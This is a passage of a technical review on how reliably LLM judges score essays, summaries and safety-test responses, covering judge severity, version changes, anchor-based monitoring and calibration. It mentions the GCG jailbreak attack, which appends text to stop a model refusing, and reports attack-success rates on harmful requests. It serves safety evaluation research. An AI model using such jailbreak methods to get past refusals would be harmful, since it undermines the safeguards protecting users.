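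Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting the criteria to the outputs they happened to see. The study is good evidence that criteria change during grading, but it was small. The developers also did not regrade a fixed set of outputs at the end, so the study does not show how much the changes would alter a failure rate.

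*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but questioned whether this was genuine drift or a response to those particular outputs. The difference matters when a tester reuses the criteria, because a rubric written while reading one system's answers may cover that system's faults well but miss those of its successor. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who rated chatbot answers over several rounds showed drift and tended to merge separate criteria into a few overall impressions.

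Later studies that asked people to judge the same material twice got very different results. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in the same texts before and after a longer period of labelling. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was higher for experts (0.51) than for non-experts (0.39). Some labels may have changed because people got better at the task.

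*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) hid repeated items in a fairness rating task. The rater gave the same score 54% of the time and came within one point 86% of the time. By contrast, the main annotator for *ToxiFrench* (2025) labelled 500 French comments for toxicity twice and gave the same label 97–98% of the time, despite being unsure about nearly 10% of the comments. Judging whether a comment is toxic probably leaves less room for inconsistency than choosing a point on a scale. These figures measure consistency but can't show whether people became stricter, because they don't include the direction of the changes.

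### Twelve LLM judges and the same essays

Language models can score the same material many times without tiring, which makes much larger experiments possible. Sunkavalli used 2,377 student essays. There were 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 English essays from a 2012 competition on automated scoring. Twelve LLM judges from four companies scored each Portuguese essay at least three times. Only eleven scored the English essays, because the provider of the twelfth had withdrawn it by then. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The study took about 110,000 model calls and cost around $460.

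On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points above the human average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points below it. This 219-point spread is more than a fifth of the scale. The human scores came from websites that mark practice essays and do not identify their markers, so they are a weak guide to the correct standard, but they do not affect the spread between the judges.

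Two trained raters had scored each English essay, so the judges can be compared with them. On average, the two raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages spanned 15–33% of it. Eleven judges will span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. By that measure, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters'.

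Despite these differences, every judge's correlation with the human scores on the Portuguese essays was between .47 and .56. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If x is the human score, y is the judge's score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, then:

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ (x − x̄)² × Σ (y − ȳ)²]

A judge who takes 200 points off every essay also lowers ȳ by 200. Each difference y − ȳ stays the same, and so does r. In this invented example, Judge B gives every essay 200 points less than Judge A:

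| | Human | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 400 | 450 | 250 |
| Essay 2 | 600 | 650 | 450 |
| Essay 3 | 800 | 750 | 550 |
| Correlation with human | | .98 | .98 |
| Essays that pass at 600 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A tester who chose the judge with the highest correlation in Sunkavalli's study would pick Claude Opus 4.6, which gave scores 147 points below the human average. Correlation also doesn't measure how much of the scale a judge uses. A judge that gave only scores between 480 and 520 could still correlate perfectly with people who used the full range.

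As an alternative, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) use a latent-trait model in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* to estimate each item's quality, once from a judge's ratings and once from human ratings. They then measure how far apart the two sets of estimates are. They conclude that the judge is stricter or more lenient than people if the two sets are equally spread out but far apart. However, their model gives each judge its own thresholds and assumes the same bell curve for quality every time. If a judge became uniformly stricter, the thresholds could shift to account for this and leave the quality estimates nearly the same, so the measure could miss the kind of change it is meant to detect.

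### New versions of the same judge

Sunkavalli also compared older and newer versions of five judges on the Portuguese essays. The table gives the change in average score and a 90% interval for the change in weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with human scores that penalises large disagreements most.

| Version change | Change in average score | Change in agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
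| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in severity were too large to be plausibly due to chance, even after Sunkavalli allowed for testing several pairs. Some may have come from changes the hosting company made to the software that runs the models, rather than from changes to the models. The effect on the scores is the same either way for a tester who uses a hosted judge.

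Agreement with humans clearly changed in four of the five cases, and the Llama result was inconclusive. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that a new version of a judge would change in severity but not in agreement, so that anyone who tracked only agreement would miss the change. Weighted kappa is partly sensitive to severity because it compares the actual scores, whereas correlation compares only their pattern. A tester can use a fall in kappa as a sign that a judge has changed, but cannot tell from it whether the judge became stricter or by how much.

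Sunkavalli's prediction that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people also failed. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places in the ranking, but the largest difference behind a swap was 0.029 on the kappa scale, and chance alone could produce differences up to about 0.107. The test could have missed smaller real effects. A tester may therefore be able to choose a judge by its agreement with people, but still needs to measure the judge's severity before using its scores to track a failure rate.

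### What correction can and cannot fix

Sunkavalli tested several remedies after the main analysis. The simplest was to compare a judge's scores with human scores on a small sample, then add the average difference to the judge's other scores. The table shows the typical error on essays outside the sample, averaged over all judges.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Typical error (points) |
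|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Average difference | 100 | 160 |
| Average difference and spread | 100 | 154 |

The first ten essays brought most of the benefit. Even with 100, the typical error was 160 points, because judges and people disagreed about individual essays as well as about the overall standard. Adjusting the spread helped slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. Matching the whole distribution of scores did worse, with an error of 178 points, because it fitted the sample too closely.

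The remaining errors matter most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the small model Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays wrongly and passed 1% wrongly, judged against the human scores. After correction with 100 human-scored essays, it failed only 10% wrongly but passed 16% wrongly. The judge was still wrong about 26% of essays, and its pass rate was about 6 percentage points too high. A safety failure rate is also the share of cases on one side of a cutoff, so correcting a judge's average score does not guarantee a correct failure rate.

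Correction worked much better for comparisons over time. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two groups of equally good essays, its average score would have appeared to fall by 133 points. Correcting each version separately with 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. A single school's estimate would have been within about 13 points of the true change 95% of the time. Correction helps averages over many essays more than individual scores because disagreements about single essays largely cancel out.

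Detecting a new version took even fewer essays. Sunkavalli had the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and tested whether the average difference was zero. This check would have detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms about 5% of the time. The difference between versions on a single essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. A shift of 133 points is therefore obvious, but the 19-point shift between the Opus versions is easy to miss. Detecting that smaller shift reliably took about 100 essays. The check needs no human scores, so testers could repeat it regularly.

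Scoring the same essay repeatedly and averaging the scores made them more stable but did not remove severity. For 9 of the 12 judges, a single scoring was reliable by the study's standard, and the other three needed two. Yet on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's scores were further from one trained rater's scores than the other trained rater's were.

A correction may also fail when the instructions change. Rewording the Portuguese instructions barely changed the judges' order of severity (rank correlation .89), but rewording the English ones changed it much more (.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges much stricter and others more lenient. A single correction also cannot remove severity that varies with the quality of the essay, as severity did on three of the four English sets.

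When a judge gives several scores in one response, its overall impression can influence all of them, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper judges for each score separately, which reduced the effect in five of them and roughly halved the group's median. When people and judges scored the same English essays on the same qualities, no judge had a larger effect than the more affected of the two human raters, although Sunkavalli's first comparison had suggested that LLM judges might have a larger effect than trained people. These results are a reason for care in safety tests when one call asks a judge to rate several kinds of harm.

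### People and language models rating the same summaries

Sunkavalli measured severity against human scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* instead used its separate many-facet models of human and LLM ratings to examine whether the two groups agree after adjusting for severity. Eight people, three of them experts, and seventeen fairly small open-weights models had rated the same news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

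The two sets of summary quality estimates had a correlation of only .37. Agreement was much better when the researchers used only the three experts and the seven largest models, with a rank correlation of .69, so weaker raters among the people, the models or both partly explain the low first figure. But even in the smaller group, how hard a summary was for people to rate consistently had almost no relationship to how hard it was for the models, with a rank correlation of .09.

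The difference was greatest for factual consistency. The researchers counted a case as hard if its ratings differed from the model's predictions by more than was typical for that group of raters. 75% of the consistency ratings were hard for the LLM judges and 51% for people. For coherence the pattern reversed, with 35% hard for the LLM judges and 57% for people. Checking consistency means comparing each claim with the source article, which may be difficult for small models. A safety evaluator faces a similar task when deciding whether a dangerous instruction would work.

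The study cannot show whether the LLM judges were stricter than people. It analyzed the two groups separately and set the average severity of each to zero, which would hide any difference between them. Setting the average θ to zero in every round causes the same problem.

### Scoring harmful responses again

Scoring essays and summaries differs from judging safety. Essay graders use much of the scale and broadly agree on what makes writing good, whereas safety evaluators mostly see acceptable responses, look for rare failures, and often disagree about what counts as harm. Sunkavalli's 219-point spread therefore cannot be converted into an expected error in a failure rate. Two studies did re-score responses to harmful requests.

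For *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) collected responses from two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, to 520 harmful requests. They used an attack called GCG, which adds text designed to stop the model refusing. They scored the same responses with eight evaluators from published research: a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four sets of instructions for GPT-4o. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand, using written criteria.

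The attack succeeded on 4.2% of the Llama 2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama 3 responses, according to the human labels. Automatic evaluators gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7% on the same Llama 3 responses. That range spans about 1.5 in log-odds, nearly three times the drop between the two invented rounds at 4.7% and 7.6%. A tester who changed evaluators between rounds could therefore report a large change in safety even if the model had not changed.

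All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the human labeller counted as harmful. Evaluators can therefore agree on most responses but disagree on most of the failures. In one disputed case, Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two classifiers flagged the story for violence, while another evaluator treated it as parody.

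Which model appeared safer also depended on the evaluator. OpenAI's moderation classifier marked 3.5% of the Llama 2 responses and 7.7% of the Llama 3 responses as harmful. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, marked 4.4% and 1.9% respectively, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The human labels showed little difference between the models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a similar reversal between two Claude models.

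These disagreements are more than differences in severity. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 harmful Llama 3 responses, 14 of them to requests for misinformation. The moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the human labeller considered harmless, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. Across both models, the moderation classifier flagged 58 responses and the human labeller flagged 48, but only 13 responses were flagged by both. A severity estimate based on the totals would put the classifier close to the human standard, even though most of the responses it flagged were ones the human labeller considered harmless.

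Changing the cut-off for failure can affect the failure rate as much as changing the evaluator. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5. The failure rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as failures, but 1.3% if only a score of 5 counted. Moving the cut-off on another judge's 0–10 scale hardly changed the rate, because most of that judge's scores were near 0 or 10.

The human labels came from one person, so they are a useful reference but not a final answer. Wan and colleagues gave that person's criteria some flexibility. Instructions for weapons counted as harmful even if they would not work, but fake news counted only if it could cause harm. Another reasonable set of criteria would give different rates.

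Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. Zhang collected responses from six models to the 400 requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the responses under 12 sets of instructions, all based on the same definition of harm. The sets differed in whether the judge had to assess each claim separately or the response as a whole, and in whether it was given the role of an expert.

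The judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful, depending on the instructions it was given. Simply rewording the instructions, with the structure and role kept the same, could change this share by as much as 20 percentage points. The next table compares the two sets of instructions that gave DeepSeek V3's lowest and highest rates. The last column converts the change into log-odds, the scale on which the many-facet model measures severity.

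| Model tested | Failures, lenient instructions | Failures, strict instructions | Rise in severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 1.36 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 1.71 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 1.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0.51 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

The last column differs too much between models for one severity value to describe each set of instructions. The figures for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 are imprecise because they rest on few failures, but they are still far below the others. A tester who switched from the lenient to the strict instructions and re-scored only GPT-4.1's responses would estimate the change at 0.51. Applying that estimate to Claude Sonnet 4.6 would leave 1.2 units unexplained, and the tester would wrongly conclude that Sonnet had become much less safe. Stored responses should therefore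 come from several systems, including ones similar to those the tester wants to compare.

Copyright requests caused most of the variation in the overall failure rate. Across the 12 sets of instructions, the failure rate varied by 39.6 percentage points on copyright requests and by no more than 5.4 in any other category. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate was only about 12 points higher under the strictest instructions than under the most lenient. A tester could therefore make the overall rate much more stable by reporting copyright separately.

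Zhang had no human labels, so Zhang could not determine which instructions were best. The order of the models was fairly stable, but models with similar rates often changed places. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe under all 12 sets of instructions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate than GLM-5 under most sets and a higher one under some. Large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than small ones when the judge's instructions may have changed.

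## Monitoring: detecting and correcting a change of judge

In the re-scoring experiments, the researchers already knew that the judges were different. In continuous evaluation, an LLM judge scores a product's responses as they arrive, and a falling average triggers an alarm. The alarm may be false if the company that hosts the judge has updated it without announcing the change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a monitor that can tell a changed judge from a changed system while scoring continues. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) proposes a rule for handling the scores after the judge changes.

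### How the monitor works

Li's monitor runs two tests side by side. The main test checks for a drop in the quality of the system's responses. It combines scores from a cheap judge, which scores every response, and a stronger judge, which scores about 30% of them. The anchor test checks whether the stronger judge has changed, using 200 stored responses that people have already rated. After every five live responses, the monitor picks one of these anchors at random and has the current strong judge score it again. Because the anchors stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift their scores.

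For each anchor, the monitor calculates the gap between the judge's score y and the human rating h. Both run from 0 to 1, and the formula keeps the gap in the same range:

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

Before monitoring starts, the monitor calculates q, the first judge's average gap over the whole anchor set. It then tests whether later gaps still average q, rather than 0.5, the gap of a judge that agrees exactly with people. A judge that was always harsher than people therefore causes no alarm as long as it stays equally harsh.

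### A test that stays valid at every look

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the analyst runs it once, after a number of observations chosen in advance. Monitoring repeats the test after every observation. If 20 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, but the risk still grows with each one. As *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains, classical tests lose their guarantees when the decision to stop depends on the data.

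Li's test instead treats evidence as winnings in a fair betting game, an approach that Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) review in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor, it multiplies the stake by:

1 + λ(q − g)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses using only earlier anchors. If q = 0.50 and λ = 1, a gap of 0.40 multiplies the stake by 1.10 and a gap of 0.60 multiplies it by 0.90. If the judge has not changed, the expected stake stays at 1 however many anchors are used. If the judge has become stricter, the stake tends to grow. With a gap of 0.40 every time, it would pass 100 after 49 anchors. The monitor uses a separate bet to check whether the judge has become more lenient.

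If the judge has not changed, the chance that a stake of 1 ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, no matter how often anyone checks. This is Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a player who stopped each game on reaching 100 would finish with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. With five quality criteria and two directions, Li's monitor makes ten bets, so its total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

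The guarantee requires an exact baseline. Li's experiments replayed stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score as before. A live judge's scores often vary a little from one call to the next, so q is an estimate. Over a long enough run, a small error in q could cause the test to report a change even though the judge is the same. Scoring every anchor several times at the start would reduce this risk.

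### Error rates and delays

When a judge becomes stricter, scores fall on both the live responses and the anchors, and the main alarm may go off before the anchor alarm. The monitor therefore waits for a set number of further responses, the *guard window*, before attributing the drop to the system. If the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm or within the guard window, the monitor reports that the judge changed.

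Li tested the monitor on 1,498 chatbot responses and 1,498 summaries of online posts, all with human ratings. The strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each simulated run had 1,200 responses, and any change came after the first 300. One change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The other gave the original judge stricter instructions, which lowered its average score on most criteria by 0.04 to 0.23. The table shows the results with a guard window of 300 when only the judge had changed.

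| Change of judge | Material | Runs with the correct verdict | Median delay in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Chatbot responses | 60 of 60 | 498 |
| New model | Summaries | 50 of 60 | 555 |
| Stricter instructions | Chatbot responses | 57 of 60 | 370 |
| Stricter instructions | Summaries | 60 of 60 | 205 |

When nothing had changed, the anchor test gave a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs on chatbot responses and 2 of 60 on summaries. An ordinary test repeated after every anchor gave false alarms in 75% of such runs on chatbot responses and 67% on summaries. An older change detector, tuned in advance on unchanged runs, had a false alarm rate of only 8% on chatbot responses, but it also detected the new model only 8% of the time.

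The monitor needs enough anchors to keep pace with the main test. When Li used only 50 anchors, scored one after every 20 chatbot responses, and made the judge much harsher, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 98 of 120 runs. A longer guard window also reduces these errors. With the stricter instructions, lengthening it from 50 to 300 responses cut them from 29 to 10 in 120 runs on chatbot responses. But a longer window delays the verdict when the system really has changed.

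In half of those 120 runs, the system had also become worse. The monitor reports only the judge's change in such cases, so a team would have to test the system again once it had a judge it trusted. The main test detects only falling scores, so a more lenient judge cannot cause a false alarm about the system, but it can hide a real decline. Even with an unchanged judge, the main test detected a worse system in only 41 of 60 runs on chatbot responses and 56 of 60 on summaries. The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score everything.

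Li's criteria were qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. For pass-or-fail safety verdicts, the delay before an alarm would depend heavily on the choice of anchors. Suppose a judge becomes stricter by 0.4 in log-odds. On borderline anchors, its pass rate would fall from 50% to 40%, and even with an ideal bet, the test would need about 150 anchor scores to raise an alarm. With anchors that fail only 4.7% of the time, it would need about 630. At one anchor for every five live responses, the delay would be about 750 live responses with the borderline anchors and 3,200 with the others.

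### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item as:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the judge's assessment on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight of that criterion. The constant b sets where the scale starts. The function g turns the total into the score the judge reports.

If only b changes, every total moves by the same amount and the items stay in the same order. Zhang and Yang call this a change of *origin*.

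A change in the weights a judge gives its criteria can alter the order in which it ranks proposals. Suppose one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 5 and 8. A judge that counts soundness double puts the first proposal ahead by 20 to 18, but one that weights the two criteria equally puts the second ahead by 13 to 12.

If g becomes flatter, different totals produce the same score and the judge loses *resolution*.

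To see which changes occur in practice, Zhang and Yang collected 14,882 judge calls, most of them on 348 machine-learning research proposals that human reviewers had assessed. They compared three pairs of judges with downloadable weights and later added two pairs of hosted models. They used 48 of the proposals as anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed ones, and the table gives results for the rest. Kendall's τ measures how closely two sets of scores agree on order, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship.

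| Old and new judge | Change in average score (standard deviations) | τ between versions | τ when each version scored twice (old, new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 and 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.51 | 0.70, 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34, 0.76 |

Newer judges were therefore not always stricter, and they are not always more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on four datasets, and the only upgrade that clearly improved accuracy was from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up.

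### Calibrate, re-score or withhold

Zhang and Yang propose running both versions on a set of anchors, about 200 calls in all, before the new judge scores anything important. Their rule then asks three questions in order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell cases apart? | More than half its scores are identical, or its scores for sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
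| Has the order changed? | The versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Re-score everything with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Has the origin moved? | The versions give different pass-or-fail verdicts on more than 10% of anchors | Calibrate |

To calibrate is to use the anchors to work out a conversion from old scores to new ones, such as adding a constant.

The case for withholding comes from Mistral Small 3.2, which gave 93% of the proposals the same score. No conversion can recover differences that the scores do not contain. The model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, so it failed at turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the instructions cut the share of anchors with the most common score from 90% to between 50% and 73%, so a judge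 that fails this check may need new instructions rather than replacement.

Safety teams would have to adapt the first warning sign. In a normal safety test, most responses deserve the same top mark, so even a good judge would give far more than half of them the same score. The check makes sense only on anchors that include many failures and borderline cases.

Re-scoring can be necessary, as the change in Gemma shows. The new version was stricter than the old one by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of the proposals, but more lenient by 0.20 on the middle third and 0.43 on the strongest. Zhang and Yang tried five conversions fitted to 40 anchors, and all five predicted the new scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores did. Yet the new Gemma matched the human reviewers' soundness ratings better than any of the other five judges did. Because a change in how a judge ranks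 proposals can be an improvement, there is reason to re-score old material instead of rejecting the new judge.

The best evidence for calibration comes from two hosted models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and gave a different verdict on 12.5% of them, but it still separated sound from flawed proposals well. These results met the rule's conditions for calibration. On 220 other proposals, the two versions disagreed on 33% of verdicts before calibration and 19% after. A pair of DeepSeek models also met the conditions for calibration, but Zhang and Yang did not check the result on a larger set.

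The rule's second question is its weak point. In all three downloadable pairs, and on the anchors for the GPT pair, the two versions agreed with each other less than either agreed with itself. Applying the rule literally would therefore mean re-scoring for Qwen and GPT, which Zhang and Yang treat as cases for calibration. Their trials on the hosted models used only the separation check from the first question and the 10% limit from the third, so the re-scoring branch has one clear example and no independent test. It also needs a margin for how much reordering a team can accept.

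### Why averages recover but individual verdicts do not

Sunkavalli found that a simple offset removed almost all of a false 133-point decline in average essay scores. Zhang and Yang found that even a conversion fitted to the full set of proposals reduced the spread of the individual score changes by less than 8%. Both results can hold because an offset removes the average change but leaves each item's deviation from it. For Sunkavalli's most variable pair of judges, whose score differences had a 104-point spread, the average over 1,000 essays would be uncertain by only about 3 points, but any single score could easily still be 100 points off.

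The same pattern can appear in safety verdicts. Suppose that, after correction, the old and new judges each fail 50 of the same 1,000 responses but agree on only 30 of those failures. Both failure rates are 5%, so a trend in the rate could remain valid after the switch. But the judges disagree on 40 responses. A team that uses the list of failures to decide what to fix, or blocks a release because of one severe failure, could therefore act differently depending on the judge.

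A correction restores even the average only if the mix of responses stays similar. With Gemma's changes and equal numbers of weak, middling and strong proposals, the new judge would be about 0.06 standard deviations stricter on average. If 60% were strong and 20% each were weak and middling, it would be 0.14 standard deviations more lenient, and the correction for the equal mix would increase the error.

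The judges' written explanations help explain why conversions miss so much. Zhang and Yang had another model compare the old and new explanations for proposals whose score had moved by at least one point. For Qwen, the assessment stayed much the same in 46% of these cases and only the score changed. For Gemma, this was true of only 19%, and in most of the rest the judge cited different defects. A conversion only adjusts the old score, so it cannot identify defects that the old judge missed.

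### What anchors cannot show

Anchors mainly show how a judge has changed on the kind of material they come from. When Zhang and Yang repeated the comparison on 48 pieces of code, Mistral Small 3.2 no longer gave nearly everything the same score, and Qwen's shift towards leniency almost disappeared. Anchors can also mislead within one domain, as they did when they overstated Gemma's average change (0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, against 0.11 on the other proposals) and understated GPT's (0.45 against 0.73). Li's anchor test pools all topics, so it could easily miss a judge that became stricter only on, say, copyright requests.

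Anchors can also leak into a judge's training data. A judge trained on the anchors and their human ratings could score them perfectly even if its standard for new responses had changed. The new Qwen correctly identified 29% of the proposals it was asked about, and the old version 12%. The gap between the versions' scores was larger on proposals that the model recognised, but these were also older and better rated, so recognition may not be the cause. Asking a judge whether it has seen an anchor is unreliable, because Gemma 3 often answered yes for proposals that it could not identify. Testers should keep anchors private and add new ones regularly.

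Human ratings can become outdated when a developer changes its policy. This has little effect on Li's alarm, because the same ratings are used in both the baseline and the later gaps and cancel out on average. An alarm would still mean the judge had changed, but the new judge might be closer to the current policy than the old ratings are.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly check in which people rate about 300 recent outputs. If the judge agrees with their majority view much less than an individual rater typically does, the team revises the judge's instructions. A person reviews the new version before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one so it can revert. This keeps the judge close to the current standard, but if the standard moved every week, scores from different weeks might not be comparable. To measure that movement,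 people could rate some old anchors again and keep both sets of ratings.

Fixed anchors also cannot reveal that an unchanged judge has become less accurate on new material. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this *judge drift*. They had a small GPT model rate conversations with a shopping chatbot from 1 to 5, and used human ratings to improve its instructions along the way. When they abruptly changed the mix of conversations, the judge's typical error with one method of improving the instructions rose from 0.38 to 0.67 points, slightly worse than with the original instructions. The judge and its instructions were the same just before and just after the change, so scores on fixed anchors would not have changed. Only human ratings of recent responses can reveal this problem.

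### A protocol for changing judges between rounds

Suppose a safety team used Judge A in its first round and found 47 failures in 1,000 responses. The provider will soon withdraw Judge A, so the team plans to use Judge B in the second round. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The team saves the first round's prompts, responses and full records of agents' actions, along with Judge A's exact version, instructions and settings.

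2. It collects 240 anchors from several systems, including the newest, and covers every category of harm. About half are borderline, and the rest are clear passes and clear failures. Two people rate each anchor under the current written rules, and the team keeps the set private.

3. Both judges score every anchor twice, which takes 960 calls. Judge B separates the clear failures from the clear passes, so the team has no reason to withhold it. Judge A contradicts itself on 10 anchors and Judge B on 8, but the judges disagree with each other on 34. Judge B is stricter on 20 of these and more lenient on 14. Inconsistent scoring would explain only about nine disagreements, so the judges probably weigh cases differently, and a single offset would not be enough.

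4. The team therefore has Judge B re-score all 1,000 responses from the first round. At the price in Li's study, about $0.0016 per call, this would cost less than $2, though long agent records would cost more. Re-scoring is cheap enough here that calibration makes sense mainly when the old responses are no longer available. Judge B finds 60 failures: 35 that Judge A also found and 25 new ones. It passes 12 responses that Judge A failed.

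5. People review the 37 disagreements without knowing which judge gave which verdict. They also check 300 of the 928 responses that both judges passed. If they find no failures among the 300, up to about 1% of the 928, or nine responses, could still be failures that both judges missed. If Judge B has passed serious failures that Judge A caught, the team revises Judge B's instructions and returns to step 3.

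6. Judge B scores the second round, with anchors mixed in to catch an unannounced update. Because an alarm can come hundreds of responses late, the team re-scores the whole round if one occurs.

If Judge B finds 76 failures in the second round, the team should compare 76 with 60, not with 47. It can still publish the 47, labelled as Judge A's result. Published reports need such labels because readers tend to compare figures with the same name. OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with its latest results unless they appear in the same table. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous edition. It cautions against treating the smaller increase as direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators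 had all changed.

The change of judge also affects the team's release limit. If the limit was 5%, the first system passed under Judge A with a failure rate of 4.7%. Under Judge B, the same responses have a failure rate of 6.0%, so the same system would now fail. Keeping the 5% limit therefore makes the standard stricter, and an equivalent limit would have to be higher. The team should choose between them before scoring the second round, because afterward it will know which limit lets the new system pass.

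## Fitted and simulated data: what latent-trait models recover

A team that re-scores all its old responses can compare two rounds without a latent-trait model, provided both rounds used the same items. The model is useful when the items differ or the old systems are no longer available, but the accuracy of its corrections depends on how well the item difficulties are estimated. Researchers have fitted such models to real safety benchmarks to see whether the estimates are stable and whether a single safety level is enough to describe each system. They have also fitted the models to simulated data, where they know the true values.

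### Stability of the item estimates

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put 5,255 items from eight benchmarks to up to 192 language models, collecting one response per item. They scored each response with the evaluator that its benchmark prescribes. They then removed items without valid scores and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067. They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each system up to eight values of θ.

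Fits without priors were unstable. Suppose the 100 safest models all pass an item and all the others fail it. A steeper curve always fits this clean split better, so the estimate of the item's discrimination grows without limit. Similarly, if nearly every model passes an item, the estimate of its difficulty can fall towards minus infinity. Clean splits are rare among thousands of human test-takers, but with fewer than 200 models and thousands of items, some will occur by chance.

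The researchers therefore added priors that make extreme values less plausible. To test the priors, they randomly split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without priors, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half on AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Some loss is inevitable because the highest estimates are partly high by chance. Even with priors, a tester who reused these estimates unchanged would give the most influential items too much weight.

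This weakens the case for estimating discrimination at all. The researchers' likelihood-ratio tests favoured estimating it, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter more heavily, favoured the simpler Rasch model on seven of the eight benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to the size of the penalty. Differences in discrimination matter a great deal for choosing informative items, but the Rasch model may be good enough for following a trend on a fixed set of items.

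### One safety level or several

Each system had eight values of θ, and the researchers used the 134 systems with complete scores to estimate how many underlying traits would reproduce the correlations among those values. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. Some measures of fit favoured three factors and others two, so the researchers firmly conclude only that there are at least two. A statistical model fitted directly to the individual items supported the same conclusion. Adding a second trait greatly improved its predictions for systems left out of the fit, a third improved them by about half as much, and a fourth improved them little.

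| Benchmark | What it rewards | Evaluator | Factor |
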